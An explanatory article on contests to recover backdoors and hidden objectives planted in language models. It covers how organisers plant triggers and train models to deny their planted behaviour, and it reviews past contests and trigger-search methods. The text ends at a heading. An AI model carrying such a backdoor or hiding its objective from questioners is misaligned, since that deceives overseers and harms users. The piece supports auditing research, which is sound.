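# Setting the difficulty of contests to recover hidden properties of language models

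## What do these contests ask, and when is their difficulty well set?

In a contest to recover a hidden property, the organisers plant something in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, then give entrants the model and tell them that something is hidden in it. In a typical task, the entrant has to find a particular phrase that changes the model's behaviour. The model answers questions, writes verse and follows instructions like any other, but when a message contains the phrase, it does something quite different, such as inserting a security flaw into the code it writes.

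The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is the payload. Security researchers call the combination a backdoor or a trojan. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and explains that the search is hard because nothing unusual happens under almost all conditions. A hidden property is any fact about a model's behaviour or training that the organisers know and the entrants must recover. Besides a backdoor, it may be a concealed objective, or a disposition, such as flattering users, that shows in ordinary conversation but that the model denies when asked. A task consists of one model, or one set of models, with one such property to recover.

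### How a property gets into a model, and why

Organisers start from a public model, the base model, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a fairly small set of chosen examples until it shows the new behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of their main base model, the chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each behaviour, they had another AI model produce 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows it, and added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would otherwise act normally. To add a trigger, organisers include the phrase in the examples that show the payload and leave it out of the others. The AuditBench team also planted each behaviour a second way, by training on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictitious model had displayed it.

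Many of the resulting models confessed when simply asked, which would reduce a contest to one question. So Sheshadri and colleagues ran an automated interrogator against them, rewrote the replies that contained a confession, and trained the models on the rewritten versions.

Real models presumably have undiscovered faults, but contest organisers plant one mainly so that they can check the answers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) makes this point about a game in which four teams of researchers investigated a model trained to have a hidden objective. The objective was to please reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The organisers taught the model about 52 invented weaknesses of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes of any kind, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the five it had not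 been trained to exploit, so the organisers concluded that it had acquired an objective and not just a list of habits. A team passed if it traced the odd behaviour to the reward models' weaknesses and listed them all. Without a planted fault, the organisers would have found it much harder to tell a correct diagnosis from a merely confident one.

The five held-back weaknesses also matter because organisers know the right answer only to the extent that training produced what they intended, so they have to check. Sheshadri and colleagues checked by running each finished model and the untouched base model through scenarios that invite the planted behaviour, and comparing how often each showed it.

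### What entrants may use, and what they must hand in

Entrants with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. White-box access also lets them read the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or its internal activations, which are the values it computes while processing a text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use slightly different categories for outside evaluators of commercial models in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add a grey-box level for partial views of the internals and reserve "white-box" for full access that includes permission to fine-tune.

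They also treat information about a model, such as its training data, separately from access to the model itself. Anthropic's game shows why this is sensible. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without the training data, a small part of which explained the hidden property. A contest that offers "white-box access" without specifying what data teams get therefore leaves much of its difficulty undefined.

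Contests differ even more in what entrants must report. They may have to say whether a hidden property is present, what kind it is, what its payload is, or exactly what triggers it.

A contest can ask whether a property is present. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) is built to answer that question, though it also tries to reconstruct the trigger. A yes-or-no answer is easy to mark, but a coin toss gets it right half the time. A contest can also ask what kind of property the model has, such as a backdoor, a concealed objective or a bias. Anthropic's teams had to identify the kind when they explained the root cause of a behaviour. *AuditBench* requires the behaviour itself. An AI agent investigates the model and submits ten guesses, and a second AI model passes the attempt if any guess captures what the organisers planted.

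The exact trigger has been the usual target of backdoor contests. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) asked entrants to discover the triggers for thousands of trojans in one model. Guessing is hopeless here. In the contest that *Competition Report* (2024) describes, each trigger had 15 positions and each position could hold any of 32,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text, which makes roughly 4 × 10^67 combinations. (Some teams nevertheless came very close to the planted triggers, by methods far better than guessing.)

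Finding one of these answers does not always give an entrant the others. An entrant who knows the trigger can find the payload by typing the trigger in and reading the reply. Knowing the payload does not reveal the trigger, and some organisers provide the payload for that reason. For example, *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a set of research contests for AI agents, includes one in which entrants receive the malicious code and must find the trigger, of at most ten tokens, that produces it. An entrant may also have good statistical grounds for thinking that a model is abnormal but no idea what the abnormal behaviour is.

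Organisers must also decide what counts as the right trigger. The trigger track of CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) compared submissions with the true triggers. The 2024 contest measured how much harmful text a submission provoked, and the contest in *MLRC-Bench* uses both measures.

### What a result can tell

The difficulty of a task is right when the result tells the organisers what they ran the contest to learn. Usually they want to learn which entrants, and so which methods, are better. Suppose that n teams attempt a task which each of them either solves or fails, and that k teams solve it. The result places every solver above every non-solver, and it leaves any two solvers tied, as it does any two non-solvers. So it separates k(n − k) pairs of teams. Twenty teams form 190 pairs, and the count runs like this:

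| Solvers among 20 teams | Pairs separated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 51 |
| 6 | 84 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 14 | 84 |
| 17 | 51 |
| 19 | 19 |
| 20 | 0 |

A task that nobody solves is at the floor, and a task that everybody solves is at the ceiling. Neither helps rank the teams, because every team gets the same mark. The number of pairs of teams that a task separates changes steeply when the success rate is near zero or one, and is nearly flat in the middle. With 20 teams, the first solver adds 19 pairs and the tenth adds one. Organisers therefore need to avoid the extremes, but they don't need to hit a success rate of one half precisely, and they can hardly predict the rate that precisely anyway.

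When a method already succeeds in nearly every run of a task, the task can still expose worse methods but leaves little room to measure improvement. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could only chat with the models identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so a better method could have gained at most four. When the agent also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it succeeded in only 37. On a different behaviour, undue deference to users, the agent succeeded in 17 of 64 runs without Petri and 41 with it. If the benchmark had contained only tasks like the animal-welfare one, Petri would have looked useless.

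People who run other kinds of contest give much the same advice. In *Challenge design roadmap*, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) write that a task should be neither trivial nor too hard. They distinguish intrinsic difficulty, which is what even the best method fails to get, from modelling difficulty, which is the gap between the best method and the worst. They recommend tasks with little intrinsic difficulty and much modelling difficulty. When every method fails, a task's difficulty appears to be entirely intrinsic, and when every method succeeds fully, the task has neither kind.

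Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues (2019) ran a contest on detecting radioactive sources in city streets. Their paper, *How to Host a Data Competition*, likewise calls data that every competitor gets right, or every competitor gets wrong, an inefficient use of resources. The paper adds that if organisers want to know how success depends on one feature of the tasks, such as trigger length, then in the simplest statistical model they learn most from tasks with success rates of about 18% and 82%. With 20 teams, that means three or four solvers on the hard tasks and sixteen or seventeen on the easy ones.

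The best average pass rate is also higher when candidates can easily guess the answer. *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)*, a set of lecture notes on exam design, reproduces a 1952 rule that puts it at 50% for questions where candidates construct their own answer and 85% for true-or-false questions, because many candidates who don't know a true-or-false answer get it right anyway. A contest where entrants only have to say whether a backdoor is present should therefore aim for a much higher share of correct answers than one where they have to find the trigger.

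Even an ideal pass/fail task leaves 90 of the 190 pairs of teams tied, so organisers need several tasks of differing difficulty. If the same ten teams solve each of three tasks, the tasks separate the same 100 pairs as one task would. If five teams solve all three, five solve two, five solve one and five solve none, the tasks separate 150 pairs. This is the basic argument for a ladder, a series of tasks ordered by intended difficulty.

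Psychologists have argued about how far to trust an index closely related to this count. Hankins (2008), in *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, promoted Ferguson's delta, an old index that divides the number of differences a test finds between people by the largest number it could find. For a single pass/fail task that k of n people solve, the index equals 4k(n − k)/n², which gives 0.19 for one solver in 20, 0.51 for three and 1 for ten. Terluin, Knol and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding Ferguson's δ*, replied that the index describes the people rather than the test. The same depression questionnaire scored 0.295 among employees, most of whom had no symptoms, and 0.977 among patients with depressive symptoms. They also objected that the index counts differences due to measurement error as if they were real.

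Both objections apply to contests. A task at the floor for students may be moderately difficult for specialists, and a task that was moderately difficult last year may be at the ceiling once everyone has read the winners' code. This is less of a problem for an organiser than for a psychologist, because the organiser mostly cares about the teams that enter this contest. Still, nobody can certify that a task's difficulty is well set without specifying the group it is set for.

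The objection about error seems hard to answer. If ten of 20 teams succeed by luck, the result still separates 100 pairs of teams, but the ranking is worthless.

<!-- Correction: the sentence above should read "The objection about error is harder to escape: if ten of 20 teams succeed by luck, the result still separates 100 pairs and the ranking is worthless." --> Hankins (2007), in *Questionnaire discrimination*, had conceded as much, calling discrimination necessary for a valid measure but not sufficient. The exam notes contain a small example. Of 12 students, 58% answered one question correctly, a nearly ideal rate, yet the students who got it right tended to have lower scores on the exam as a whole. A simple attack, meaning a cheap method that solves a task without the skill the contest is meant to measure, can do the same to a contest if half the teams happen to try it. So a middling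 success rate is only half of what organisers need; the other half is that the better methods are the ones that succeed. (Item response models, which estimate the difficulty of tasks and the skill of entrants together, help to check this.)

### Who wants a ranking?

The points about pairs apply only if the organisers want to rank methods. Some do not, and for them a contest with one solver, or none, can be a good result.

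A bounty for a new method needs only one success, because even one gives the organisers a method that did not exist before. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $4,000 and a share in authorship for a novel method that set a new record at rediscovering trojans in an image classifier, and four entries succeeded. Escalante and colleagues suggest judging such contests partly on quality, for instance with a best-paper award, because a new idea often loses to a well-tuned old one at first. It is worse if nobody succeeds, because the organisers can't tell from the result whether the problem was too hard or the task was broken.

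A recruiting puzzle should yield about as many solvers as the firm wants to interview. In *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the trading firm Jane Street describes an earlier puzzle, a hand-built network that output zero for almost every input. The firm was not sure that anyone could solve it, and says the difficulty was suitable "mostly" by luck. It learned from solvers how they worked. One student, for example, spent days working out that the network implemented a standard hash function, and found a bug that the designers had not noticed. If the aim is to find enough people to interview, the firm's 2026 backdoor contest need not count as a failure, though the entrant tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that three people fully solved one model and nobody fully solved two others.

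Contests meant for practice can be easier. The exam notes allow pass rates as high as 90% where the aim is mastery, and Anthropic valued its game chiefly as practical experience. The game was nearly useless for ranking the teams. Three of the four solved it, which separates only three of the six pairs of teams, and each of those pairs compares a team that had the training data with the one that didn't. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

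A public demonstration may even aim for no winners. In July 2026 the organisers of *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* released seven small models, one of which carried an undeclared trigger, and asked entrants to find the exact trigger sentence. ArianVR, in *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, claimed on their behalf that every open-source scanner they had tried passed the models as clean. If nobody wins such a contest, the organisers have some evidence that recovery is hard, but it is limited. Twenty independent teams, each with a 14% chance of success, would all fail about one time in 20, and teams that barely tried add no evidence. People may also suspect that an unsolved task had no solution. To address this, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the launch, so that anyone could later check the revealed sentence against it and try the sentence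 on the model.

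## How did past contests turn out?

Of four public contests held between 2022 and 2026, only the 2024 contest produced a wide range of scores. In the other three, most tasks ended with scores near the top or bottom of the scale.

### 2022: image classifiers

The earliest of the four contests, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), used networks that classify images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. The organisers trained thousands of these networks and planted trojans in many of them. A trojaned network gave the same label to any image that carried a certain pattern of random pixels. The organisers left out language models because researchers had not yet explored hard-to-detect trojans in them. The contest ran from July to October 2022, and CodaLab lists a reward of $50,000.

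Recent detectors already scored above 90% on ordinary trojans, so the organisers, Mazeika and colleagues, built harder ones. They fine-tuned a clean network to respond to a trigger, while penalising it for becoming unlike other clean networks. They also trained it not to respond to other patterns. This worked well against the published detectors used as baselines.

In the main track, entrants received labelled examples of clean and trojaned networks, then rated 1,000 unlabelled ones, half of them trojaned. The score was the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned network higher than a random clean one, so random guessing scores 50%. The best baseline scored 73.7%, and the top three teams scored 99.98%, 99.96% and 99.5%. Five hundred networks of each kind make 250,000 pairs. If the organisers pooled them all, the winner put about 50 pairs in the wrong order and the runner-up about 100,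 which is weak evidence that the winner's method is better.

The labelled examples alone don't seem to explain the result, because one of the baselines also learns from labelled examples and scored only 63.4%. Such examples do, however, let a detector learn whatever trace the organisers' training procedure leaves.

Other tracks tested entrants on different questions about similar networks. In one, entrants had to identify the payload, the label that the trojan forces, and the best team was right 98.6% of the time, against 55.7% for the best baseline. Finding the trigger was much harder. Entrants had to mark where in the image the trigger patch sat, and the organisers divided the overlap between the marked and true areas by the total area the two covered. The top three teams scored 28.4%, 28.1% and 11.1%, and the best baseline scored 6.6%. By changing the question, the organisers moved the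 best result from near the maximum score to well below half of it, although they had made the trojans in much the same way.

In one track, entrants built the trojans themselves. Each team submitted 200 trojaned digit classifiers designed to evade three fixed detectors. Against the best three submissions, the most successful detector scored between 49.3% and 54.2%, which is about chance. The organisers then trained 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them trojaned with the second-placed team's method, and asked entrants to identify the trojaned ones. The three published detectors used as baselines in this round scored 60.3%, 49.8% and 49.0%. Two teams scored 100.00%, and the third 99.7%. Anyone who had tried these tasks only with published detectors would have expected entrants to score near chance.

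### 2023: planted triggers and accidental ones

The next edition moved to language models. Each trojan paired a trigger with a harmful target text. Entrants received the target texts and some example triggers, and had to supply the triggers the organisers had planted.

Recall, one of the contest's two scores, measured how much of the planted triggers a team recovered. The best teams reached about 0.16. A simple baseline did about as well by sampling sentences that resembled the example triggers, without analysing the model. The contest was therefore too hard, but the leaderboard did not make this obvious because the scores were above zero and differed between teams.

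Entrants did far better on the other score, which measured how reliably a submitted input made the model produce the target text. They easily found working inputs that nobody had planted. A language model accepts an enormous number of inputs, and many of them will lead it to any given short text, so a search that starts from the target text tends to find an accidental trigger before the planted one. Entrants had no reliable way to tell accidental triggers from planted ones.

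The results don't show why recall was low. The methods may have been poor, or the payload may not contain enough information to single out one trigger among all the inputs that produce that payload. In the second case, a better method would also have scored 0.16.

### 2024: five models from one base

The contest at the 2024 SaTML conference, a meeting on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used five copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. According to *Competition Report*, the organisers planted the backdoors during safety training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two replies is less harmful. They tampered with 25% of these judgements, adding a trigger to the question and marking the harmful reply as the better one. Two of the organisers had earlier found that 5% was enough, so these backdoors were deliberately strong. Each finished model refused harmful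 requests unless its own trigger followed them. The triggers ranged from "ILoveAppleJuice" to a jumble of digits and punctuation.

Each team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of five models. The organisers appended each string to 2,300 questions that no team had seen, had a reward model rate the replies for safety, and added up the five models' average ratings. A lower total meant more harmful replies. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers.

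Twelve teams took part. The winner, TML, scored −33.4, about nine-tenths of the way from the score with no trigger to the score with the planted triggers. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, scored −29.7. Four teams finished between −20.4 and −17.4, one at −11.6, and the remaining five between 0.4 and 12.7. Random strings totalled about 4.2 on the organisers' practice questions, so the last four teams found essentially nothing.

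Organisers want this kind of spread, and a graded score and the variety of the five models helped produce it. On one model, seven teams covered more than 70% of the distance between no trigger and the planted trigger. On the model with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the top two teams covered more than 90% of that distance, and no other team covered more than a third.

It is less clear whether the ranking rewarded the right skill. The top two teams both relied on all five models coming from the same base. A model represents every token by a list of numbers, called its embedding, and training on a token changes its embedding. Each model's training had included the tokens of its own trigger far more often than the other four models' training had, so the teams looked for tokens whose embeddings had moved in only one model. TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between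 each pair of models and kept those that appeared in all the lists for a given model. For four of the models, that left between 33 and 62 tokens. A search for a five-token trigger then covers fewer than a billion combinations, compared with about 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary.

Mitka used his comparison to find the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" in one model. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and he guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. This gave him the full trigger except for its exclamation mark.

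The organisers say that a defender is unlikely to have several models that differ only in what someone planted in them. The third team, Cod, searched each model without comparing it with the others and finished nine points behind Mitka. If the organisers had released only one model, the top teams might well have finished in a different order.

The scoring also ranked an accidental trigger above the planted one. Mitka recovered one model's planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and scored −5.2. TML scored better, at −7.1, with a string that shares no token with the trigger. TML's answer was legitimate because the organisers had asked for strings that provoke harmful replies, but it would have been wrong in a contest to recover what they planted.

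Computing grants also affected the outcome, because two of the three prize-winning teams could not have taken part without them. Five teams, mostly bachelor's students, applied for grants, and the organisers funded all of them.

### 2026: Jane Street's dormant models

Computing requirements mattered much more in the contest that Jane Street launched in February 2026. It used a small warm-up model and three large ones, numbered 1 to 3, each with a backdoor. The warm-up was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 7 billion parameters, and the large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a write-up by a team of two, says that training the large models apparently took 20,000 GPU hours.

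Jane Street published the weights of all four models, so entrants nominally had white-box access. But a large model takes up about 600 gigabytes, and hardly any entrant could run one. For those who couldn't, the firm provided an online service that accepted prompts and returned replies or activations. An astrophysicist who entered reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that a batch of prompts could take several minutes, activations took longer, and each email address had a daily quota.

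The firm told entrants that each model had "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior". It did not reveal the payloads or name the base models, though entrants soon identified the base models from the published files. Ordinary conversation revealed very little. The forum version of *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* shows the three large models' replies side by side. All three began a haiku about autumn with leaves that dance in crisp air, and all three told the same joke about skeletons.

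Two entrants relay the results that Jane Street announced in May. tushard reports three full solutions of model 1, none of models 2 or 3, and about 15 people who found the backdoor in the warm-up. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, gives the same figures and puts the number of entrants at about 100.

The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio, spelled out in English words. Model 1 responded to a starting position for Conway's Game of Life, drawn with the letter O and full stops. The game is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The model worked through the cells one by one and then printed the next position. Jane Street did not disclose the triggers of models 2 and 3.

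A hundred entrants form 4,950 pairs. The warm-up separated about 1,275 of them, model 1 separated 291, and the other two models separated none. If the three people who solved model 1 also solved the warm-up, the four tasks together separated 1,311 pairs, or 26%, and left 85 entrants tied with no tasks solved. The judges presumably had more information, since entrants also submitted written reports. Still, Jane Street was less lucky with the difficulty of these tasks than with that of its earlier hand-built puzzle.

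Some entrants may have failed to find model 3's trigger partly because they could not get answers from the model, so its zero may not measure difficulty alone either. tushard's requests to it often stalled before it had processed any tokens, even when he only asked for a poem. The astrophysicist also found its service down on the last day.

### What the warm-up failed to predict

An easy first task helps entrants if the methods that solve it also make progress on later tasks. Here they mostly did not, and the write-ups suggest several reasons.

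Jane Street had altered only the feed-forward layers of the base model in the warm-up, and only the attention layers in the large models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen both alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position in a text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

Several entrants solved the warm-up by subtracting the base model's weights from the warm-up model's and amplifying the difference about fivefold. The amplified model recited the golden ratio without any trigger, and they then guessed that the trigger had to do with another mathematical constant. The astrophysicist considered this method too expensive for the large models and doubted that it would work on attention layers. The two-person team rented a machine and tried it on the large models, but these produced encyclopaedic text in various languages, which didn't help.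 Kruger later wrote that the same method would have revealed the Game of Life "unambiguously", but he had not tried it, and the team's experience makes his claim doubtful.

What did work on model 1 had failed on the warm-up. The astrophysicist took the main direction in which the weights of each layer had changed and looked for the tokens closest to it. On the warm-up, this gave mostly junk. On model 1, tokens made of the letter O and full stops stood out in three early layers. He passed lists of tokens to Google's AI model Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds, whereas Claude and ChatGPT saw no pattern in similar lists. An entrant who had used the warm-up to decide which method to trust would have chosen the wrong one for model 1. (The successful method then found nothing on models 2 and 3.)

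Model size also mattered. The warm-up needs about 16 gigabytes, so people with a good graphics card could run it at home and experiment freely. For the large models, every experiment beyond the online service cost money. The astrophysicist put off working on the large models' weights until the last day of the contest, then spent a few hundred euros, much of it on getting the set-up to work. Kruger rented clusters of eight high-end GPUs. A good result on the warm-up showed that someone could find a backdoor when experiments were practically free, but it was weak evidence of how they would manage on a budget.

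The warm-up's trigger was also much broader than Jane Street had intended. The model often produced the golden ratio when a prompt mentioned pi, and it did so when asked for "the first 31415 digits banana". The astrophysicist sometimes got the same reply with the constant e. This made the backdoor easy to find by accident, but it slowed him down, because so many prompts worked that he suspected he had not found the real trigger.

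The right grid triggered model 1's payload, but the same grid after the words "Solve this:" got an ordinary reply expressing confusion, and so did a grid drawn with the letter X. An entrant with roughly the right idea could therefore easily see nothing unusual and move on, whereas on the warm-up such an entrant saw the payload and could narrow down the trigger from there.

### Confident wrong answers

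Many entrants mistook other unusual behaviour in the large models for the backdoor. Jane Street's update listed the common mistakes, according to tushard and Kruger. When greeted with "hello claude", the models responded as if they were Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but DeepSeek's models were already known for this. Standard jailbreak prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safety training, produced odd behaviour unrelated to the backdoors. Model 3 also sometimes switched to German.

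On 23 March Kruger announced that he had solved the warm-up and all three large models. He had worked on them for six weeks, logged more than 5,000 prompts and replies, analysed the weights on rented hardware and set up a panel of five AI models to debate his hypotheses. His triggers were short statements placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. They were "You are The Dormant One" for model 3 and the warm-up, "You are Edward Earth" for model 2 and "Current date: October 2025" for model 1.

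Kruger asked the models to say "I hate you" 100 times, a request inspired by a well-known paper on backdoored models. They normally refused, but complied when he used his triggers. In his controls on model 1, other months of 2025 had no effect, and neither did October of other years. He had also looked up the people behind the puzzle and treated their published interests as clues. Model 1 was the only large model that anyone solved, but Kruger claimed it was the hardest, because the organisers had designed each model to resist the method that solved the one before. Before the answers came out, another entrant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

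On 12 May Kruger added a retraction saying he had been wrong about every model, including the warm-up. He now thought the models had complied because DeepSeek-V3 readily plays along with whatever role a prompt suggests. He also reported that his analysis of model 1's weights had turned up the O and full-stop tokens, but he had discarded them as noise in favour of "October". The two-person team analysed the same model in a similar way, focused mainly on other layers, and arrived at a theme of renewable energy. So at least three entrants used roughly the same method on model 1, and only one of them arrived at the Game of Life. They differed in which tokens they took seriously, and perhaps in which chatbot they consulted, so it would be rash to rank their methods by the result.

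More careful entrants also went wrong. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, an early version of tushard's account, tushardahiya was confident he had found a real family of triggers in model 1. He had asked the model for a function that checks a login against a database. The model's code normally compared passwords in scrambled form, which is safer, but with "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it compared them as plain text. The effect vanished when he moved the phrase into the user's message or removed the colon. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also produced the effect, as did "Hello.", but 2026 and "bananas" did not.

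A pattern this irregular could have been a warning, since someone who plants a backdoor is unlikely to want it to respond to "Hello." and four years out of five. But each control showed that some specific detail of the prompt mattered, as it would with a real trigger. In the later version, tushard concedes that the changes may be false positives. He had been more cautious about model 2. He had a prompt that seemed to work reliably on it, but when he tried the same prompt on model 1 he got the same kind of response, so he concluded that he had not found model 2's trigger.

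The two-person team ran the most demanding controls. Their candidate payloads were endless repetitions of a word: "ODE" for model 1, "Secret" for model 2 and "REF" for model 3. They used an automated search guided by the model's gradients to find strings that set off each repetition. They also checked whether such strings exist for any model and any word. When they swapped the words, for instance by searching model 1 for a string that produces "Secret", the search did much worse. On the untouched DeepSeek-V3, it found no reliable triggers for any of the words. They also applied their whole procedure to an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the model it was trained from, and found no coherent payload.

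These experiments made the team more confident that they had found planted backdoors, although they still described their answers for models 1 and 2 as uncertain. The official trigger for model 1 looks nothing like theirs. The controls still support the conclusion that the repetitions came from Jane Street's fine-tuning and were specific to each model. But fine-tuning also has unintended side effects, which are just as specific to each model. For example, the astrophysicist also saw model 3 repeat words such as "banana" endlessly, but outsiders can't tell whether this is related to the backdoor while Jane Street keeps that model's trigger secret.

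Comparing a suspicious prompt with similar prompts was not enough, and neither was comparing the contest model with its base model. The team wrote that they had no principled way to distinguish a real backdoor from a quirk, and that the organisers had been "intentionally vague" about what to look for. The two payloads that entrants identified correctly were easier to recognise, because reciting the golden ratio in words and computing the next position in the Game of Life are too elaborate to be accidents. When a model stops hashing passwords or repeats a word, the behaviour might be planted, but many fine-tuned models misbehave in such ways without anyone planning it.

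### The results side by side

The contests of 2022 to 2024 had no pass mark, so the best scores stand in for the number of solvers.

| Contest | Task | Solvers or best scores | Did the result separate the entrants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | Sort clean from trojaned image classifiers | 99.98%, 99.96%, 99.5% | Hardly, at the top (ceiling) |
| | Name the label that the trojan forces | 98.6%, 96.2%, 95.5% | A little, at the top |
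| | Locate the trigger patch | 28.4%, 28.1%, 11.1% | The top two from the third |
| | Final round: sort classifiers with evasive trojans | 100.00%, 100.00%, 99.7% | Hardly, at the top (ceiling) |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | Recover planted triggers in a language model | Recall of about 0.16 | Not meaningfully; a simple baseline did as well (floor) |
| SaTML 2024 | Find a trigger for each of five 7B models | −33.4, −29.7, −20.4 (planted triggers: −37.7) | Yes, though the top two relied on comparing the five models |
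| Jane Street 2026 | Warm-up, 7B | About 15 of about 100 | Partly: 26% of pairs |
| | Model 1, 671B | 3 | Little: 6% of pairs |
| | Models 2 and 3, 671B | 0 | No (floor) |

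## Why are such tasks often solved at once or never?

Arithmetic explains much of why such tasks are often solved at once or never. In an illustrative contest, far simpler than any real one, the trigger is a sequence of k words. The organisers drew each word at random from a list of V = 10,000, so there are V^k possible triggers. A solver can make up to B = 1,000,000 guesses and never repeats one. Each guess reveals only whether the payload appeared. The solver's chance of success is the share of possible triggers that the guesses can cover, min(1, B/V^k).

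If some signal also shows when each word is right, regardless of the other words, the solver can find the words one position at a time. Each position takes at most V guesses, so all k positions take at most kV.

| Words in the trigger | Possible triggers | Chance of success with a million guesses and no signal | Guesses needed with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | certain | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 million | 1% | 20,000 |
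| 3 | 1 trillion | one in a million | 30,000 |

Without the signal, no trigger length gives an intermediate success rate, and adding one word can make the task hopeless. With the signal, the solver finds three words using 3% of the budget and could find 100 using all of it, so a leak of the signal can make the task trivial.

### Nothing to follow

Without the signal, a guess with two of the three words right gets the same ordinary reply as a guess with none. The solver cannot tell that it was close, so it doesn't know which guesses to improve on.

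Entrants in the 2023 trojan contest could measure their progress towards producing the payloads, but not towards finding the planted triggers. They had the text of each payload, so they could calculate how probable the model made it after any input. This probability rises gradually, so a program can swap one token, keep the change if the payload has become more likely, and repeat. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that most participants came close to the maximum score of 1 for producing the payloads, while recall of the planted triggers stayed near the level of random sentences.

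In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) showed why such tasks are often solved at once or never. They started their search at planted triggers they already knew. The search stayed at only 5.5% of these triggers in the practice model and about 33% in the final one. From the rest, it moved to a nearby input that produced the payload more reliably, so even a search that found a planted trigger by luck would usually have moved away from it.

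### Steps larger than the differences between entrants

In the illustration, each added word multiplies the number of possible triggers by 10,000. Suppose entrants can make between 100,000 and 10 million guesses, a 100-fold range. A one-word trigger takes at most 10,000 guesses, so everyone finds it. A two-word trigger takes up to 100 million, so the entrant with the fewest guesses has a 0.1% chance of finding it and the entrant with the most has a 10% chance. To separate these entrants reliably, the organisers would need a task that requires between 100,000 and 10 million guesses, which they can't create using whole words from this list.

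Organisers who don't know the entrants' budgets are also relying on luck. The tasks are four orders of magnitude apart and the budgets span two, so a task will fall within the entrants' range only about half the time.

Good engineering rarely makes up for a step of this size. Straznickas and colleagues tuned their search to force an output in 17 seconds on average, down from 120 with the standard settings. In the illustration, that sevenfold gain would raise the chance of finding a two-word trigger only from 1% to 7%.

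Requiring several triggers at once also makes entrants less likely to stumble on a near miss, because the probabilities of hitting each trigger multiply. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes an attack that spreads several trigger tokens over different parts of the prompt and produces the payload only when all of them are present. This sharply reduces accidental activations, which helps an attacker, but a contest organiser who copies the design also removes the accidents that might have given entrants a start.

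### Signals that remove all the difficulty at once

The signal lets a solver find each word separately, so the guesses needed for each word are added instead of multiplied. For a three-word trigger, this cuts the search from a trillion guesses to 30,000. An organiser who lengthens the trigger makes the task barely harder, since a fourth word adds only 10,000 guesses.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. They trained a small language model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and in five copies they planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" as a trigger for "positive". With about 30,000 tokens to choose from, there are some 27 trillion three-token phrases. The researchers scored each token on its own, kept the best 20, tried extending those with every other token, and kept the best 20 again, which gave at most about five million candidates.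 This worked because "seriously" alone already pushed the model towards the planted answer, and it ranked among the top five tokens in all five copies. At three tokens, the full phrase came first in one copy and second in another. A classifier with two possible answers is a much easier target than a chatbot, but the search shrinks in the same way as in the illustration. A later version of the search, in *CSO-LLM* (2026), stops when a further token no longer improves the score enough, so the solver doesn't need to know how long the trigger is.

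A payload can also provide the signal. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, considers a payload of seven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which allows about 3 × 10^31 possibilities. But a model that has learned to recite a fixed sentence has also learned the order of its words. If a solver adds the first word to an ordinary prompt, the model tends to supply the rest, so the solver only needs to try each token as the first word. Across 153 models, this method scored 0.98 at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing and an average of 0.61 for five other methods.

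No entrant in the 2023 contest identified the planted triggers, but *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) presents a search that recovered some of them exactly in under 1,000 steps. The researchers gave the search the model's logits, which are its scores for every possible next token, after the planted trigger. Many inputs lead to the same payload text, but few produce the same full set of scores. Entrants could not have obtained these scores without already having the trigger. If the organisers had published them with the payloads, nearly every entrant might well have solved the task.

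### Entrants who succeed and fail together

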